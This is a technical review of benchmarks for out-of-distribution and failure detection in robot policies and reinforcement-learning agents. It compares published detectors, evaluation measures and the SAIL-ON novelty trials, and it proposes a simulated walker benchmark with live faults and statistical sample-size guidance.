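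Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, SAFE's simpler version had an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks seen in training and 0.78 on unseen ones. The best distance-based method also had 0.81 on seen tasks but fell to 0.74 on unseen ones. These distance-based methods compare a run's distance from past successes with its distance from past failures, so they are not pure shift detectors. Park and colleagues tested five OOD detectors with a policy called OpenVLA. All five also had lower balanced accuracy on unseen tasks, and the best fell from 76% to 64%.

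### Three studies from 2026

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) measured shift detection and failure prediction separately. It tested OpenVLA on ten simulated table-top tasks for robot arms from the LIBERO collection, under seven kinds of shift, including changes to the camera, lighting, instruction and object layout. Of 1,400 shifted runs, 751 succeeded and 649 failed.

Their shift detector looks only at the first image and the instruction, before the robot moves. Its AUROC was 0.945 for telling the shifted inputs from 500 normal ones. It trained on the same seven kinds of shift, though, and a simpler detector that had seen only normal inputs scored 0.818. Predicting which shifted runs would fail was harder and took time:

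| Actions taken | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.685 |
| 30 | 0.768 |
| 60 | 0.850 |

The 60-action result looks less practical as an alarm. Of the runs that would succeed, the predictor flagged 12.5% at that step, but 51% had crossed the alarm threshold at least once by then.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compared a novelty signal with a signal for inconsistent plans. They used six real tasks and two policies, π0.5 and X-VLA, with about 80 runs for each policy on a task and no failures in the detectors' training data. They also tested on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated suite with shifts like those in VLA-Scope. The labels were task outcomes, and the main measures were the area under the precision-recall curve and a variant that takes alarm time into account. These are some of the precision-recall results on the real robot:

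| Task and policy | Novelty | Inconsistent plans | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks, π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Neither signal is always better. Seligmann and colleagues raise an alarm when either is high, but the same rule flagged nearly every successful run in one of FIPER's tests. The results don't contradict each other, because the signals and thresholds differ, but a combination rule does need testing on the task at hand. These results are grouped by task rather than by shift, so they can't show whether the novelty signal did best where conditions had changed most.

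Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, improved SAFE by training and calibrating it on deliberately altered runs. They added distracting objects or reworded the instruction, then ran the policy again. The tests used OpenVLA and a policy called π0 in LIBERO simulations, and π0 and its variant π0-FAST on a real robot, with shifts such as clutter, new objects and different lighting. The labels were again success or failure. These are the F1 scores, averaged over nine alarm thresholds:

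| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beats SAFE in every column, but with π0 on the real robot, a detector that always predicts failure beats both. F1 again rewards constant alarms because failures are common. That detector's F1 depends only on how often the policy fails, and its score of 0.73 corresponds to a failure rate of about 58%.

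The study also reports a "ROC-AUC", but constant alarms score 0 under its method instead of the usual 0.5, so its figures cannot be compared with the ROC-AUC figures in *SAFE*.

### What each label can support

With shift labels, a tester can check whether a detector notices a particular change and, if the onset is known, measure the detection delay. Shift labels can't show whether the alarms would prevent accidents. With failure labels, a tester can check whether alarms separate good runs from bad ones, but the result applies only to the policy and mix of conditions tested. A better policy or milder shifts could change the result even if the detector stayed the same.

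A benchmark should publish labels for both shift and failure for every episode, with counts for all four combinations. This takes little extra work in simulation, because the tester already knows which episodes were altered and the simulator can record the outcome. A developer could then recompute the results for a different mix, such as one where shifts are rare, as long as the detector behaves similarly within each group.

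*VLA-Scope* shows how much failure labels can add to shift labels. The shift detector missed 216 of the 1,400 shifted runs, or 15%. Shift labels count all these misses equally, but only 45 of the missed runs ended in failure, so the detector missed 7% of the failures among shifted runs. Zhu and colleagues do not report how the policy performed under normal conditions, where a shift detector should stay silent even if the robot is about to fail, so the total share of failures it would miss is unknown.

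## Why have shared benchmarks been slower to form for sequential decisions?

Benchmarks for deployed agents exist. In 2021, two teams (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, and Danesh and Fern) each built a test suite because they knew of no established one. Five years later, Mittag and colleagues wrote that the field is "no longer devoid of resources" and did not present OOD-RL-Bench as the first of its kind. But deployed agents still lack a suite that competing groups all use. Offline reinforcement learning seems to lack even a candidate, which would be a public set of logged state-action pairs labelled as familiar or unfamiliar.

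Shared benchmarks took only slightly longer to form for sequential decisions than for image classification. Six years passed between the classifier-confidence baseline of 2016 and the first OpenOOD, and seven between the first paper by Sedlmeier and colleagues and OOD-RL-Bench. But the image field was much larger, and more than 100 papers with incompatible settings gave many people a reason to want a common test. Danesh and Fern credit shared benchmarks with much of the rapid progress on images, but the field's size probably also helped produce those benchmarks, since more people were available to build them.

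### Nine papers and 36 possible comparisons

The table below covers nine detection papers from 2019 to 2026. One of them, *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023), comes from research on "novelty", a term for sudden and lasting changes that an agent's designers did not anticipate. Its agents learn a model that predicts their next observation. The detector raises an alarm when an observation's surprise under the model exceeds a bound computed from the model itself, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

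| Paper | ID data | Shift | What counts as OOD | Measures | Detectors compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedlmeier and colleagues, 2019 | Grid world | Start and target swap sides | The mirrored world | Average uncertainty | Multi-head networks, dropout |
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021 | Cartpole, Pendulum, Pong | Altered physics or degraded images | Whole altered episodes | AUROC | Dropout, DropConnect, ensembles |
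| Danesh and Fern, 2021 | Seven control and running tasks | Eight sensor and dynamics faults | Steps after onset | AUROC, delay, false alarms | RIQN, simpler predictors |
| Haider and colleagues, 2023 | Cartpole, HalfCheetah, Reacher, Pusher | Five action and physics faults, plus Danesh and Fern's sensor faults | Steps after onset | AUROC, F1 | PEDM, RIQN, nearest neighbours |
| Zollicoffer and colleagues, 2023 | MiniGrid, Atari, DeepMind Control | Changed rules, objects or physics | Everything after the change | AUROC, delay, false alarms | World-model bound, RIQN |
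| Nasvytis and colleagues, 2024 | Noise stream, Cartpole, Acrobot, Reacher | Correlated noise, plus Haider's faults | Steps after onset | AUROC, detection time | DEXTER, PEDM, change detectors |
| Aljaafari and colleagues, 2025 | Cartpole, Reacher | The same noise and faults | Steps after onset | AUROC | DEEDEE, DEXTER, PEDM |
| Mittag and colleagues, 2026 | LunarLander | Nine recorded and live faults | Steps after onset, against healthy twins | Matched-time AUROC, FPR95, delay | PEDM and seven others |
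| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | D4RL logs | Noise on logged actions, or a different log | All noisy actions, or all of the other log | AUROC, F1 | DOSER; others in a toy task |

Two papers are directly comparable if they report the same measure for some of the same faults in the same environments. Only four of the 36 possible pairs meet this standard. Haider's paper is comparable with Danesh and Fern's, with Nasvytis's and with Aljaafari's, and the last two are also comparable with each other.

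Even these four pairs have complications. Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the published RIQN results. Nasvytis and colleagues replace any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, but Haider and colleagues do not. The Nasvytis and Aljaafari papers match best, but they share an author, Christian Schroeder de Witt.

Researchers reuse one another's detectors more readily than one another's tests. At least nine of the 36 pairs share a named detector, usually PEDM or RIQN. But a detector's results are hard to interpret when the test changes. RIQN raised false alarms on 7% to 17% of normal steps in Danesh and Fern's own tests, but its false alarm rate averaged 31% in four Atari games tested by Zollicoffer and colleagues. Atari may be harder for RIQN, or the settings used there may not have suited it.

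Tests with the same name can also differ. Six of the nine papers use some form of Cartpole. Danesh and Fern change its gravity from 9.8 to a value between 9 and 11, and the policy's average reward falls from 500 to 405. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro vary gravity from 0.98 to 98. They also test detectors only where the trained agent fails, while Danesh and Fern avoid faults that make the agent fail quickly. Zollicoffer and colleagues' version gives the agent images instead of positions and speeds.

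### Causes in the problem itself

As Nasvytis and colleagues point out, reinforcement-learning data have no counterpart to an image's class label, and this matters most for offline data. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) paired states from an expert Walker2d log with random actions and tested whether its uncertainty score could separate these pairs from the logged ones. The AUROC was 0.845, but the paper notes that many of the random actions were in-distribution. If 31% of them were, a perfect detector would also score 1 − 0.31/2 = 0.845, so without better labels nobody can tell whether this detector was excellent or mediocre.

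In a simulator too, it can be unclear which observations to label OOD. In one of Zollicoffer and colleagues' tests, an agent had learned to walk through a door from left to right and had never needed to look back at it. The researchers then disabled the goal, and the detector often raised an alarm when the agent saw the open door from the far side. That view comes from the same environment as the training data, but the training data don't cover it, so it is OOD under one of the two common definitions and not under the other. The researchers counted only contact with the disabled goal as novel. By that standard, the detector's accuracy was 0.49, and it rose to 0.91 when they trained the agent from both sides of the door.

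For most tests of deployed agents, though, the missing classes are a weak explanation. Five of the nine papers inject a fault at a known step and treat the later steps as OOD. These five largely agree on the label but still use different faults, policies and environments.

Another difficulty is that the test data depend on the policy. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, the follow-up to OOD-RL-Bench, uses ten policies for each environment that differ only in their random seeds. The published intervals for LunarLander imply that AUROC varies across policies with a standard deviation of about 0.02 for PEDM and about 0.09 for Lyapunov divergence. Three other detectors (ensemble disagreement, kernel density and an autoencoder) have average AUROCs within about 0.02 of one another, so two groups that each trained a single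 policy could easily rank them differently.

Dependence on the policy would matter little if detector rankings hardly changed between policies, and some large differences do persist. PEDM's average AUROC was more than 0.07 above CUSUM's in all six environments. This dependence also doesn't prevent sharing. Anyone can use Danesh and Fern's recorded trajectories to test a detector that only reads observations, without running the policy. Image detectors depend on the classifier in much the same way, and OpenOOD dealt with that by giving every detector the same classifiers.

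Faults also transfer poorly between simulators. The follow-up screened nine faults in six environments. Of the 30 combinations of fault and environment that involve editing a recording, 25 passed, compared with 14 of the 24 that need a live run. For example, scaling the dynamics made the simulation numerically unstable in HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Ant, the three environments with running bodies. The researchers had wanted at least six faults per environment but had to settle for four.

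Some of these failures reflect the screening rules, which required each fault to produce five distinct levels of effect. A benchmark with only two or three levels could have kept more faults. Since noise, dropout and a regime switch passed everywhere, a common suite of sensor faults looks feasible now, though one for dynamics faults is harder to build.

Even a single research group can change a fault's definition between papers. In OOD-RL-Bench, a fault called "action-conditioned dynamics" makes movements up to 2.5 times as large when the agent takes a particular action. In the follow-up, the fault with that name shrinks movements to as little as a fifth of their normal size.

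### Causes in research habits

Most groups train their own policies, although sharing one requires little more than publishing a file. Mittag and colleagues released their policy along with their code and full results. If other groups start publishing results on it, the lack of a shared policy was probably an obstacle to shared benchmarks. Something else explains the delay if they download the policy and still invent their own faults.

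The computation needed for live simulation seems to be a minor reason for the delay, at least for small tasks. OOD-RL-Bench runs 20 episodes of up to 500 steps for each of its four live faults, or at most 40,000 steps in total. Adding a matching fault-free episode for each one would double that to 80,000, compared with the 210,000 steps used to train the policy. Programming is probably the greater burden, since each live fault needs code that changes the state inside a particular simulator. Testing on real robots is harder, and Zollicoffer and colleagues say that real-world experiments on novelty are often infeasible.

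Researchers in offline reinforcement learning usually rank methods by return, and the field adopted shared benchmarks quickly once it had a measure that everyone wanted to improve. In 2020, Levine and colleagues described benchmarking in the field as "less well established" and pointed to D4RL, which some of them had helped to create. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) named D4RL and RL Unplugged as the two most widely accepted benchmarks. It also reviewed a benchmark for off-policy evaluation, which means estimating a policy's return from logged data.

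Detection had no such measure, so papers checked it in their own ways. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) compared a map of its detector's uncertainty with a map of data density in Pointmass, a simple navigation task. Chen, Yan and Zhao (2025), in *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a maze to show that their method could pick out unfamiliar actions that were better than the logged ones. Wang and colleagues added noise to logged actions, while the Walker2d test used random actions. All four papers also report returns on D4RL. They had the same public logs, so a lack of data can't explain why their detection tests differ.

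This habit can do harm because return may be a poor measure of detection. The evidence from DOSER and *LRT-Diffusion* gives little reason to expect methods with better detectors to reliably earn higher returns.

### Returns that are hard to compare

Papers that evaluate methods by return also differ in which logs they use. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic* reports results on 15 D4RL logs, five for each of three simulated bodies. Its method did worse than MOPO on medium-replay, the logs with the most varied behaviour. *Dealing with the Unknown* uses the other four kinds of log but leaves out medium-replay. DOSER's comparison of ways to treat flagged actions averages over nine logs. Average D4RL scores may therefore not be comparable across papers, and leaving out one kind of log can hide a method's weakness.

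A high return doesn't always show that an algorithm has learned from the rewards either. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) replaced every reward in D4RL logs with zero or with the average reward. On many tasks, the resulting policies were very competitive with those trained on the true rewards. The paper attributes this to offline algorithms avoiding unfamiliar actions by staying close to the log. If the log contains only expert actions, the policy will act like an expert whatever the rewards are.

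A high return after training on an expert log is especially weak evidence of good detection, because flagging every action outside the log would barely lower the return. A log of mediocre behaviour is a harder test, because the learner has to depart from it to improve, and a detector that flags too much would limit that improvement.

### Open-world novelty

While these papers were appearing, another line of research tested agents on unexpected changes under the name *open-world novelty*. The largest effort was SAIL-ON, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes ten teams that designed agents and six that designed tests. The test designers kept the changes secret from the agent designers, because a researcher who designs both the agent and the change already knows what the agent will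 face.

The domains included CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly, Angry Birds and the shooting game ViZDoom, as well as image and activity recognition. By the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three domains and a separate military one. Holder and colleagues illustrate the types with chess. An opponent might try a new opening, rooks and bishops might swap starting positions, or captured pieces might return to the board after a delay.

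In each trial, an agent works through a sequence of games or other tasks. Partway through, the evaluators introduce a change without warning and keep it in place for the rest of the trial. The agent must report the change and recover its performance. A standard agent that cannot adapt provides a baseline. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes the Monopoly version, in which a trial consists of 100 games against three standard opponents. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) reports a library of about 45 to 50 changes for these tests.

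SAIL-ON's main detection measure is the share of *correctly detected trials*, in which the agent reports a change after it happens and never before. If an agent gives a false alarm in three of ten trials, misses the change in one and detects it correctly in six, it has 60% correctly detected trials and 30% with false alarms. A third measure, the detection delay, averages over only the six correct trials.

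Pinto, Renz and colleagues rejected the usual measures in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* because an agent that reports a change from the first game onwards has a balanced accuracy of 50%, but no correctly detected trials. Their new measure also penalises the early false alarms that OOD-RL-Bench ignores when it measures delay.

Pinto and colleagues say their measure doesn't depend on how many normal games come before the change. That can't be true for an agent that gives false alarms at random. If the agent has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each game, it has a 90% chance of getting through ten normal games without one, but only a 61% chance of getting through 50. Results are therefore comparable only if the normal periods are similar in length.

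The measures also vary within this community. Holder and colleagues measure recovery by dividing the agent's performance after the change by the baseline agent's performance before it. If the baseline won 75% of games and the agent now wins 60%, the result is 0.80. Pinto and colleagues divide the agent's performance by the sum of the two, which gives 0.44. *NovPhy* (2023), a physical-reasoning testbed that adopted SAIL-ON's detection measures, counts the task on which the agent detects the change as part of the delay. An immediate detection therefore has a delay of one in *NovPhy* and zero in Pinto's version.

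The Monopoly results show why SAIL-ON scored detection and performance separately. On one group of hard changes, the agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring* detected changes with 48% accuracy, twice that of the best competitor, but won only 29% of its games, while the best competing win rate was 43%. On another hard group, its detection accuracy was 32%, yet it won 82% of its games, more than the 76% it won with no change. Holder and colleagues conclude more generally that adapting well does not directly depend on detecting accurately.

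Little of this has reached the reinforcement-learning detection papers. None of the nine in the table seems to report the share of correctly detected trials. Zollicoffer and colleagues come closest, using the vocabulary and some of the test environments of novelty research, but they report average delay, false positives and AUROC. OOD-RL-Bench reviews related work on images, time series and reinforcement learning but leaves out SAIL-ON, although both communities had spent years modifying the same cart-and-pole task.

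One practical obstacle is that SAIL-ON counts whole games, while most of the nine papers count time steps. Researchers could apply SAIL-ON's measure to steps, but the results would look much worse. If false alarms were independent, even RIQN's lowest reported false-alarm rate of 7% would spoil about 97% of trials that began with 50 normal steps.

SAIL-ON's secrecy would also be hard to combine with an open benchmark like OpenOOD, where anyone can download the test images and repeat a result. Holder and colleagues consider it essential to hide the changes but concede that this makes results hard for peer reviewers to verify. As a partial compromise, the Monopoly evaluators periodically published small sets of changes they had already used and kept the rest for later evaluations.

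## What must a fair benchmark for state-action data specify?

A fair benchmark must state which shifts it covers, because no detector can find every possible shift. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved this for detectors that judge one input at a time, even if they know the exact distribution of the normal data. Such a detector gives each input a single score, and some inputs usually share a score. Some shifts can then change the inputs without changing how often each score occurs, and the detector does no better than guessing on those shifts.

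Suppose a controller normally issues command A 40% of the time and commands B, C and D 20% of the time each. A detector gives higher anomaly scores to commands that are rarer in the normal data. A fault then turns every C and D into a B. B, C and D are equally rare in the normal data, so 40% of commands get the lower score and 60% get the higher one both before and after the fault, and the AUROC is 0.5. Another detector could catch this fault by treating B as the most suspicious command, but it would do worse than guessing if the fault turned every B and D into a C.

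Over 100 steps, a monitor could count the commands and notice that B had become three times as common. But the theorem applies again if we treat the 100 steps as one input, because any single score for the window will miss some other shift.

### What a detector can learn from normal data alone

Detection is harder still when normal and shifted data overlap. If the fault makes the controller issue only A, the detector that uses the true command frequencies gives every faulty command the lowest anomaly score, and its AUROC is 0.2. A detector that wrongly ranked A as the rarest command would score 0.8, the highest possible here. A benchmark with this shift would therefore give the less accurate model of the normal data a higher score.

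Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think such overlap is implausible in the usual image tests, since a collection of animals and vehicles would never include a photograph of a house number. But a policy with Gaussian noise can take any action, so its normal actions overlap with almost any set of unfamiliar ones.

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked whether a learner that sees only normal data can approach the best possible detector as its data grow. It can't if every shift is allowed, because normal and shifted data may overlap. Suppose a command makes up 10% of a machine's normal data and 50% of its data after a fault. Flagging that command reduces total errors if more than one input in six comes from the faulty machine, and increases them if fewer do. The learner can't tell whether to flag it, because normal training data don't show how common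 faults will be.

Ruling out overlap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data doesn't guarantee that detection is learnable. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable across all non-overlapping shifts only if the number of possible inputs is finite, but a joint angle can take infinitely many values. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, even though AUROC doesn't depend on how common faults are.

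The same work gives a condition that is useful to benchmark designers. When the normal data come from one of a finite list of distributions, a detector can learn the task if and only if a single rule is close to the best possible on the normal data and on every permitted shift at once. A benchmark fails this condition if it labels the same command normal in one test and OOD in another, and nothing else distinguishes the two cases.

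Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that detection becomes learnable if a fixed minimum distance separates normal from shifted data, or if the two don't overlap and one of them has a smooth density. Their learner accepts an input only if no permitted shift could have produced it. When there is a minimum distance, the learner follows a nearest-neighbour rule that accepts anything within that distance of a logged example and flags the rest. For example, if unfamiliar commands always differ by more than 0.1 volts from every command the policy can issue, the learner accepts a command of 0.3718 volts when the log contains one of 0.3717.

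The rule may require a very large log. For a walking robot with six motors, each taking commands from −1 to 1, dividing each range into intervals of width 0.1 gives 20⁶ = 64 million combinations of commands, and the policy may use different ones in every state.

All these learning results assume that the training examples are independent, and Fang and colleagues also assume that they have class labels. But the steps of an episode depend on one another. The impossibility results should still apply to episodes, since independent steps are a special case of a sequence, but the positive results may not.

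### The requirements and the errors they prevent

| What the benchmark must specify | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| A fixed dataset and the behaviour policy behind it | Testers mistake a gap in the log for an action the policy never takes |
| Separate tracks for offline pairs and deployed runs | A detector that needs the next state gets credit for a job in which nobody knows it |
| A label rule, with a check for overlap | Familiar data carry the label OOD, as in the D4RL test where half the OOD set was ID |
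| Several severities of each shift, chosen in advance | A detector gets credit for reacting to something present in every episode |
| Several policies and environments | One unusual policy decides the ranking |
| The information that each detector receives | Extra information passes for a better method |
| Separate shifts for tuning | Developers fit a detector to the faults in the test |
| Results for trivial baselines | An easy test passes for a hard one |
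| Results for each shift before any average | The mix of shifts decides the winner |

The deployed track also needs matched-time comparisons, false alarms counted per healthy episode, and labels for both shift and failure.

**Behaviour policy.** Wang and colleagues tested whether DOSER's reconstruction error follows the true probability of the data. The correlation between the error and the negative log-probability was 0.97 on an artificial mixture of four bell curves, where they could compute the probability exactly. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay log, they didn't know the behaviour policy's probabilities, so they estimated them with a VAE, and the correlation was 0.78. They caution that VAEs model varied behaviour poorly. The lower correlation could therefore reflect a weakness in DOSER, in the VAE or in both, and a documented behaviour policy would have let them tell which.

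A benchmark must specify which actions detectors receive and whether they can query the simulator. When an engine sticks in OOD-RL-Bench, the main record contains the policy's command, while a separate field contains the action the engine carried out. A detector that read both could flag every step where they differed, without learning anything. A detector that could query the fault-free simulator would have a perfect model of the healthy machine, which nobody has for a real robot.

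A benchmark needs to report results separately for detectors that use the policy network's internal features, because they can't run on a policy whose internals are inaccessible. These features may also be poorly suited to detection. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise image detectors that rely on the features or uncertainty of a classifier trained only on known classes, and see no simple fix. A policy network similarly learns features for choosing actions, and these may not capture what is unusual about a state.

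**Tuning.** The shifts used for tuning should differ from the test shifts in kind, not only in severity, just as OpenOOD v1.5 uses different categories for tuning and testing. Otherwise, a developer who tunes a window length on a slightly weak motor has also tuned it for a very weak one.

A fair benchmark should include a range check, a clock and a nearest-neighbour rule as baselines, since all three take very little compute. The range check exposes tests in which the unfamiliar actions are illegal commands, and the clock exposes labels that depend on time. The nearest-neighbour rule is a stronger baseline. It has some support from Garov and Chaudhuri's theory, and it matched PEDM on severe HalfCheetah faults in Haider and colleagues' tests. A complex detector should have to beat the best of the three on each shift.

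An average FPR95 doesn't show how much a detector's results vary between shifts. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM and the time-series detector have almost the same average, at 37.8% and 38.4%, but across the nine shifts PEDM's FPR95 ranges from 0.8% to 87.6% and the time-series detector's from 0% to 94.5%.

### A proposed design: unfamiliar actions for a simulated walker

The benchmark design below is a proposal. It takes live faults, healthy twins and delayed readings from Mittag and colleagues, correlated sensor noise from Nasvytis and colleagues, and separate tuning data from OpenOOD. Its main additions are a behaviour policy with exactly known limits and a measurement of what each unfamiliar action does.

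The walker has two legs and six motors, each of which accepts commands from −1 to 1. Two trained controllers produce the log. At every step, controller A acts with probability 0.9 and controller B with probability 0.1. The tester limits both controllers' commands to between −0.8 and 0.8, then adds uniform random noise of up to 0.2 to each motor's command.

Choosing the controller afresh at each step makes B's share of the visits 10% in every state. If one controller ran each whole episode, B might account for most visits to some states and almost none to others, and the tester would have to estimate its share in each state.

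Because the noise is bounded, each state has two known regions of familiar commands, one around A's choice and one around B's. A command counts as unfamiliar if, for each region, at least one motor is more than 0.1 beyond the edge. Commands that are neither familiar nor unfamiliar are not scored, which creates the kind of gap that Garov and Chaudhuri's theory requires. B's commands are rare but familiar, so a detector that penalises rarity will raise false alarms on them.

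The tester takes 1,000 states, each from a different recording that the detectors haven't seen, and draws one familiar command for each. The test then compares these with four other sets of commands:

| Commands | How the tester chooses them | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.1 to 0.2 beyond the familiar regions | 1.0 |
| Far | 0.4 to 0.6 beyond them | 1.0 |
| Swapped | Logged in another state, unfamiliar in this one | 1.0 |
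| New proportions | B acts half the time instead of a tenth | 0.70 |

Every command is legal, so a range check scores 0.5. The swapped set is hard for detectors that ignore the state, because its commands are ordinary elsewhere in the log. The last set contains only familiar commands in different proportions. It is OOD only under the "different process" definition, so its result belongs in a separate column.

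The known probabilities also give the highest score a detector can reach in that column, and without that figure a perfect result would look mediocre. If A's and B's regions don't overlap, the best possible detector scores B's commands above A's. A random test command comes from B and a random familiar one from A in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of pairs. In another 50%, both come from the same controller, and these pairs count half, so the highest possible score is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

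### Measuring what an unfamiliar action does

A simulator can show what would have happened after an action that is missing from the log. The tester returns the simulated walker to a logged state, applies the unfamiliar command once, and lets controller A continue without noise for 500 steps. The tester then repeats the run from the same state with a familiar command. If the familiar command leads to a return of 80, an unfamiliar command that leads to 84 was beneficial, and one that leads to 30 was harmful.

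Each run can stop at 500 steps because, with a discount of 0.99, later rewards carry less than 1% of the total weight. Testing one familiar and three unfamiliar commands (near, far and swapped) in each of 1,000 states takes 4,000 runs, or at most two million simulator steps. The log has to store the simulator's full internal state, because the policy's observations may leave out information needed to restart from exactly the same point.

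The results depend on which policy takes over after the command. A command that tips the walker forward might be harmless if A can recover, but disastrous if another policy takes over. The tester should therefore use this test on a learner's value estimates only if they are estimates for A. To test estimates for another policy, the tester has to repeat the runs with that policy in control.

DOSER uses learned models to sort unfamiliar actions into beneficial and detrimental, and these measurements would provide the missing check on that sorting. On HalfCheetah's medium and medium-replay logs, Wang and colleagues found that substantially more of the policy's unfamiliar actions were beneficial than detrimental, while on medium-expert the two were about equal. Resets would show how often the models sorted actions correctly, and whether a detector gives high scores to the actions whose values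 the learner has estimated wrongly.

### Live faults with random onsets

The deployed track uses ten walking policies trained with different seeds. It includes six faults, each at three severities: a weak motor, a motor that weakens gradually, a heavier body, a slippery floor, correlated sensor errors and delayed readings. The simulator applies all six during live runs, so the policy reacts to false readings as well as altered physics. Wind and low gravity are used only for tuning.

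The tester sets the severity levels in physical units before running any detector. A weak motor, for instance, delivers 90%, 70% or 40% of the commanded force. The published results include the return lost at each level, because a policy may compensate for a large physical change.

Each fault begins at a random step between 100 and 600. OOD-RL-Bench starts every fault at step 166, so a timer set to go off at step 167 would have an almost perfect detection delay. The benchmark's matched-time AUROC would not reveal this if developers used the timer only to trigger the alarm and left the scores unchanged.

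Scoring stops as soon as the faulty walker or its fault-free counterpart falls, because an alarm after a fall comes too late. The tester records the fall as a failure. Averaging the results by episode keeps long runs from counting more than short ones.

Every policy completes ten runs for each combination of fault and severity, for a total of 1,800 faulty runs. Each policy also completes 30 healthy runs, 300 in all, which provide the twins and are used to count false alarms. Setting thresholds requires more healthy runs from each policy. If a detector's threshold is the highest score in n healthy runs, the chance that the next healthy run exceeds it is at most 1 in n + 1, if the runs are interchangeable. Limiting that chance to 1% therefore takes 99 runs for each policy, or 990 in all.

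The total is 3,090 runs, or about 3.1 million steps if each lasts 1,000 steps, which is a modest amount of simulation. Some of the software already exists. Mittag and colleagues expect that adding a similar environment to their framework would require an adapter for healthy runs and a small wrapper for live faults.

### How many episodes are enough?

A detector that raises no false alarms in a small test may still raise many in use. If its true rate is p per episode, the chance of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

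| Healthy episodes without a false alarm | Highest plausible rate per episode |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty episodes without a false alarm can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about one in seven. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 episodes with no false alarms, or about 473 if one occurs. In the walker design, the 300 healthy runs support a claim about the average over ten policies. Each policy has only 30 runs, so even if none has a false alarm, a rate of 9.5% remains plausible for that policy.

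Counting steps instead of episodes makes a test look far more precise than it is. Twenty episodes with 334 steps each after the onset contain 6,680 steps. If the average correlation between two steps of the same episode is only 0.1, those 6,680 steps carry about as much information as 6,680 ÷ (1 + 333 × 0.1) = 195 independent steps.

The usual remedy is to resample whole episodes, a method called the *bootstrap*. With 100 faulty episodes, the tester draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, keeps each one paired with its healthy twin, and recomputes the average. The tester repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. If there are several policies, the tester first resamples the policies and then the episodes within each.

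The bootstrap fails when there are no false alarms. Every resample of 20 clean episodes is also clean, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The table above gives the right answer in that case.

Mittag and colleagues bootstrapped over episodes, and with only 20 episodes their intervals were wide. For CUSUM's drift in healthy runs, the AUROC was 0.637, with an interval from 0.528 to 0.738. The standard deviation between episodes was 0.257, so it takes about 100 episodes to estimate the average to within 0.05, and more than 600 to estimate it to within 0.02.

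Running more episodes with the same policy doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between policies. In the follow-up to OOD-RL-Bench, the AUROC of Lyapunov divergence had a standard deviation of about 0.09 across LunarLander policies. For a detector that varies this much, the 95% interval around the mean AUROC is about ±0.11 with five policies and ±0.06 with ten. Ten episodes from each of ten policies therefore give a better estimate of the mean than 100 episodes from one policy.

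### Are simulated shifts realistic enough?

Simulated faults are tidier than real ones. A real motor may weaken, overheat and begin to stick at the same time, and nobody may know when the trouble started. Simulation is therefore better for ruling detectors out than for approving them. An engineer has little reason to trust a detector on hardware if it misses a 60% loss of force in a simulated motor, but a detector that catches the loss still needs to be tested on hardware.

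A small set of real faults could show whether a ranking from simulation holds. Suppose engineers record 20 real faults, each caught by exactly one of two detectors. If the detectors were equally good, the one that ranked higher in simulation would catch 15 or more of these faults only about 2% of the time. Such a result would be fairly strong support for the simulated ranking, at least for faults of that kind.

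Robustness test suites for policies could supply more varied shifts. They already contain code for changing the conditions, and they measure how much performance a policy loses. Seligmann and colleagues used one such suite, LIBERO-Plus, to test failure detectors. Where a suite alters conditions from the first step, a tester would have to make the changes start at random times and add matching runs without them. Designers of robustness tests also have reason to prefer changes that hurt policies, but a detection benchmark needs harmless changes too, or it can't show which detectors raise false alarms.

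### Will researchers overfit a fixed benchmark?

Detectors will probably be tuned to the benchmark to some extent. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that some image detectors rank well because they were developed on ImageNet, and the same could happen with six published walker faults. Unlike a fixed set of photographs, a simulator can produce new tests to the same specification. Each year, the organisers could release a version with newly trained policies, new random seeds and one or two new faults, then rerun the older detectors on it.

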